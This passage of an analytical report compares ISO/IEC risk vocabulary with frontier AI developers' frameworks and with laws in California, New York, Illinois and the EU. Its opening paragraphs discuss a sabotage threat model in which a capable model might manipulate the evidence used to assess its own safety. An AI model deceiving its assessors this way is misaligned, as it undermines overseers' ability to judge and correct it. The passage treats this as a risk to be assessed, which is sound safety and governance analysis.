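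The ISO terms lose some of the meaning, however. A reader who sees only "risk source" can't tell whether the danger comes from a malicious employee or from the model. Anthropic also requires a "strong argument" that the sabotage will not happen. This resembles a risk criterion, but it concerns the quality of the case for safety, not the size of the risk.

The standards' terms also don't convey that an AI system might manipulate the evidence used to assess it. Anthropic warns that the most capable models might have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. The standards tell assessors to consider how reliable their information is, but information can be unreliable without any deception, as when a factory pressure gauge is inaccurate. A threat model of sabotage should therefore state the possibility of manipulation in plain words.

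This threat model is easy to translate because Anthropic published it. In February 2026, Anthropic also released a longer report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports because it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. If a company publishes only a threshold and a test score, a reader would have to guess the events and consequences.

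### Marginal risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, while marginal risk is what a model adds to dangers that would exist without it. They are easy to confuse because both involve a subtraction, but a model can have high residual risk and low marginal risk.

Suppose researchers ask groups of novices to complete a harmless exercise that resembles making a dangerous virus, and give each group different help.

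| Help available to the novices | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| The internet and other tools of 2021 | 2% |
| The best rival model | 20% |
| The new model without safeguards | 26% |
| The new model with safeguards | 22% |

With safeguards, 22% of novices still succeed. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the tools of 2021, but only 2 compared with the rival model. A company could truthfully report any of these figures, and a reader who saw only the 2-point figure would think the model almost harmless.

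The standards can describe each row of the table. An assessor could estimate the likelihood and severity of an attack in a world with the model and in a world without it. But the definitions of risk in ISO 31000 and Guide 51 do not include a baseline, and neither document names the difference between two levels of risk. A developer who writes "marginal risk" therefore needs a separate definition of the term.

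The closest idea in ISO/IEC 23894 is comparing a new AI system with the one it replaces. This comparison suits a hospital that stops using its old system. But a new chatbot usually enters the market alongside existing ones, so attackers can choose whichever helps them most.

Baselines also vary between companies and between threats. In its tier for known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team without the model's help would need one of a small number of leading specialists, for example if it had only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two dates, so the two-year gap understates the difference between the baselines.

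A fixed baseline captures cumulative increases in risk that a baseline that moves with the market can miss. In the example, ten successive models could each raise novices' success rate by 2 points, taking it from 2% to 22%, although no developer would have reported a marginal risk of more than 2 points. With the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, the tenth developer would have to report the full 20-point increase.

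Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has a similar weakness. If two companies had models that could guide someone through a complete attack, each could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack. On a literal reading, each model would then look less serious because the other existed.

Marginal risk is still worth considering. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own may prevent few attacks while depriving doctors and researchers of a useful tool. But marginal risk measures only the difference one decision makes, so a regulator also needs the absolute level of risk to tell whether the world is becoming more dangerous.

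Anthropic's current policy tries to cover both absolute and marginal risk. Its reports must state the remaining absolute risk, and the company says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that its own systems matter less given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the company relies partly on this argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

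These rules make the argument easier to check, but they don't make marginal risk a quantity that readers can compare across companies. To allow that comparison, a report would have to give the risk with the model, the risk without it, and the date and contents of the baseline.

### The Shanghai framework

A Chinese framework follows the standards' sequence more closely than most. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that develops models, and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Its stages are risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. As in ISO 31000, "risk evaluation" is a separate step after analysis, but the framework uses "mitigation" where the standard uses "treatment".

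The framework describes a threat by its *deployment environment*, its *threat source* and the *enabling capability*. For a biological attack, these could be a public chatbot, a user who wants to kill, and the model's knowledge of viruses. In ISO terms, all three would be risk sources, including the user and the capability that Annex B leaves out.

The Shanghai framework also sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Both serve as risk criteria, and the yellow lines resemble the early checks that Ziosi and colleagues found in Western frameworks. The framework is therefore good evidence that a developer can follow the standard process and add the missing sources, but matching stages don't guarantee that a framework uses every term as ISO defines it.

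### Certificates and vocabulary

A company can adopt a management system without adopting the standards' vocabulary, as Anthropic has. Anthropic announced that it had received ISO/IEC 42001 certification from Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body. The announcement presents the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as part of the company's approach to responsible AI, along with its safety research and its method for training models to follow human values. But version 3.4 of that policy does not mention 42001 and refers to standards bodies only as possible reviewers of developers' safety arguments.

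The two facts are compatible because 42001 requires processes and records but doesn't prescribe the wording of public reports. A reader would need the certificate's scope statement to know whether it covers the teams that write the Risk Reports.

OpenAI's governance framework describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and its security and privacy programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards. Both are weaker claims than certification, and a company informed by a standard may have taken only a few ideas from it.

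OpenAI also takes part in work on new standards through its support for Appia, which it describes as an effort to make safety practices work across organisations, jurisdictions and the supply chain. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would help readers judge whether a test was good enough, but readers would still need a shared definition of risk to know what the test was evidence of.

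## Do laws require developers to follow the standards?

California and New York require large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate international standards, but neither state requires a particular standard or term. Illinois has passed a similar law that requires a yearly audit. In the EU, following certain standards brings a legal advantage, but ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not among them. Overall, the law pushes developers towards using legal definitions, although the EU's definition of risk is the same as Guide 51's.

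### Three ways to give a standard legal force

A law can require companies to describe how they use standards. It can presume that a company that follows a standard has met a legal requirement. Or it can require an audit against the standard.

Suppose a risk standard defines 30 terms, and one company, Alder, uses all of them in its reports while another, Birch, uses none. A duty to describe treats both companies alike, as long as each publishes an honest account of what it does. A presumption gives Alder an advantage, because a regulator who thinks Alder's risk management is inadequate has to prove it, while Birch has to show by other means that it meets the law. An audit against the standard puts the most pressure on Birch. Even then, Birch might not have to change the terms it uses publicly if the standard, like 42001, doesn't cover the wording of reports.

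### California's duty to describe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier AI framework. According to the bill's digest, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

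This wording doesn't specify a standard, so a developer can choose ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework or an information security standard, and use as much or as little of it as it likes. A company describes its approach whether it writes "we define risk as ISO 31000 does" or "our approach is informed by ISO/IEC 42001", but readers learn its definition of risk only from the first.

A regulator could argue that a company required to describe how it incorporates standards must incorporate some. A developer might argue that it can write that it uses none, because rejecting standards is also an approach. The regulator's reading seems more natural, but even then, one standard on network security might be enough.

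SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to national and international standards, which it can do in full without aligning with any of them. Publishing a framework under the law is therefore not evidence that its terms match ISO's. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the duty sound stricter, stating that frameworks "must show alignment" with these standards.

SB 53 defines some terms itself. Brookings summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as covering outcomes with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework contains the same two figures, probably because of the statute. No ISO/IEC definition of risk includes such figures.

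International standards could still influence the statute. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the state's technology department must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", partly to reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". These three terms determine who has to comply and do not define what counts as a risk.

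The draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 might be relevant to that review because it defines "foundation model", a term that California's SB 53 also uses but defines slightly differently. The ISO/IEC draft includes models that people can adapt to many tasks in a single domain, while SB 53 covers only models designed for "generality of output". A model that only designs proteins might therefore meet the ISO/IEC definition but not California's.

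### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which an amendment signed in March 2026 brought closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it handles incorporating national standards, international standards and industry consensus best practices. The developer only has to describe its approach, though a single sentence about being "informed by" a standard would probably not be detailed enough.

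The developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, so its voluntary commitments have some legal force. For example, if a developer's framework promises to report every risk before and after safeguards, using the ISO terms, the developer may break the law by reporting only the risk after safeguards. A developer that made no such promise could report the same way without breaking the law. This could encourage vagueness, because a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to leave out any definition it doesn't have to give.

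The Act mostly describes its other duties in developers' own vocabulary. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a framework must cover thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations a developer applies, and its review of those mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The nearest terms in ISO 31000 would be risk criteria, risk treatment and risk evaluation, but a developer that follows the statute's headings will write "thresholds" and "mitigations".

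Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that frameworks must explain a company's "compliance with industry safety standards". "Compliance" sounds stronger than "approach", but it is weak evidence of a stricter duty because it comes from a journalist's paraphrase of a law modelled on California's.

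The main difference is that, from 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification. A first violation of the Act can cost up to $1 million, and later violations up to $3 million.

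The auditor will presumably check the company against the Act and the company's own framework, not against ISO/IEC 42001. A 42001 certificate would be a poor substitute for the audit, because it covers a management system within a scope the company chose. But an auditor can't check whether a company has "mitigated" a risk without knowing what the company means by the word. The audit might therefore do more than the duty to describe standards to push developers to define their terms.

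### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as a bank's credit-scoring model. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard, written at the European Commission's request, that turns such requirements into technical specifications. Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this *presumption of conformity* means public authorities have to disprove conformity.

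Not every European standard gives a presumption of conformity. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 22989 and 23894 among the texts Europe has adopted, and CEN has since approved 42001. A bank that follows all three still gets no such presumption for its credit model. The label "EN ISO/IEC 23894" therefore makes the document look more legally important than it is.

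The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec for standards in ten areas, including risk management. They may use ISO or IEC standards as a basis only if these are compatible with the Act, including its definitions. The decision also gives rules for choosing terms:

- The new standards must share a common set of terms, taken from international standards as far as possible.
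- They must not contradict a definition in the Act.
- If a definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the standard must point out the difference and state that the Act's version prevails.

ISO/IEC terms are preferred where the Act doesn't define a word. The Act does define "risk", as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the decision requires the drafters to use that definition.

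### Why ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 were not enough

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, explained its objections to existing international AI standards in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Its main objection is that these standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

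The objection rests partly on the organisation-centred meaning of risk. The brief describes the ISO/IEC approach as very different in its "risk objectives and definitions". But two objections would remain even if ISO/IEC changed the definition. First, the Act regulates products, so its standards must address each AI system throughout its life, whereas 42001 governs an organisation. Second, a document that contains only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity. The brief doesn't name 23894, but that standard contains only guidance, so it couldn't support the presumption however it defined risk.

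The brief describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", although new standards could refer to some of its clauses. The Commission's FAQ also says that 42001's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore requested a separate standard, EN 18286, which the European bodies approved in June 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed EN 18286 as "not harmonized" that month, so approval alone had not given providers the presumption of conformity.

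The main objection is a little too broad, since a company can adopt public safety as an objective under ISO 31000. But the standard doesn't require it to, and a regulator needs more than an optional objective.

The brief gives the views of its seven authors, not the Commission's official position. It also draws on an earlier analysis with the same lead author, so the two are not independent. Still, European standards writers reached a similar conclusion on risk management. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024), their AI committee, JTC 21, had declined by September 2024 to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO/IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context".

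### The European standard on risk management

JTC 21 is writing its own risk management standard, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*. The "pr" means it is a draft. The enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment, began in May 2026. Finland collected comments until 9 July, and Germany's public consultation runs until 11 November.

A formal vote would normally follow the enquiry. But according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European bodies will skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote will save time, but the first edition could keep a definition that national experts object to.

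The catalogue lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, 19 months after the deadline in the Commission's 2025 request. That request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it. The Commission must also review the finished text before anyone can rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

The table compares some of the draft's definitions, in shortened form, with those in the ISO/IEC documents.

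| Term | Draft European standard | ISO/IEC AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Effect of uncertainty on objectives (22989) |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or interference with fundamental rights | No entry in 22989 |
| AI system | Machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs for explicit or implicit objectives, with varying levels of autonomy | Engineered system that produces outputs for objectives people have defined (22989) |
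| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems | Unintended use that can result from the predictable behaviour of intended users (final draft of 42005) |
| Performance | Ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose | Measurable result (22989) |
| Continuous learning | Training that continues while the system is in operation | The same (22989) |

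The draft cites ISO/IEC Guide 51 for its definition of risk and takes several other terms from the AI Act. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, also has some influence, since the draft takes "continuous learning" from it.

Several of these definitions suit frontier AI better than the ISO/IEC ones. According to a note, foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so Birch could not exclude misuse by terrorists by arguing that they aren't its intended users. The reference to other systems expressly includes AI systems, which helps describe agents that influence one another. Interference with fundamental rights could cover a stolen election. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" makes autonomy a matter of degree, which is closer to how developers use the word than the definition in ISO/IEC 22989 is.

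Like 42001, the draft sets no limit on risk. Providers must establish objective criteria for what is acceptable, just as users of 42001 set their own criteria. But the draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", so a provider would find it harder to justify a limit by its own interests alone.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Joint Research Centre notes that the Commission's request excludes the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, so none of the requested standards covers those models' systemic risks. The new standards should still apply to high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model. If a company built a credit-scoring system on a frontier developer's language model, it would have to manage the risks of the whole system, but the standards would not require the model's developer to find out whether the model could help a novice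 grow a virus.

For systemic risks, developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed. The code does not carry the presumption of conformity, which is "unique to harmonised standards" according to the FAQ. A developer can cite its adherence to the code as evidence that it complies, but authorities do not have to presume that it does.

The code can still influence a developer's vocabulary more than the standards do, because it addresses the developer's own legal duties. A company that follows the code has a practical reason to describe sources of systemic risk as capabilities, propensities and affordances, but no comparable legal reason to use the headings in Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894.

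### Which definitions developers have to use

When a statute defines a term, a developer must use that definition to work out its duties under the statute. This matters most for companies that operate in several jurisdictions. Suppose an AI system fails and causes 30 deaths and $200 million in damage. The outcome is below both of California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, but even one of those deaths would meet the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". In ISO terminology, the deaths are a "consequence".

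A developer could describe the failure once by its source, event and consequence, and then apply each law's label to that description. The American laws allow this, and because they require a developer's framework to discuss international standards, the framework is a natural place to define terms taken from those standards. But a developer can meet that requirement without defining the terms, whereas it can't ignore the definitions in the statutes.
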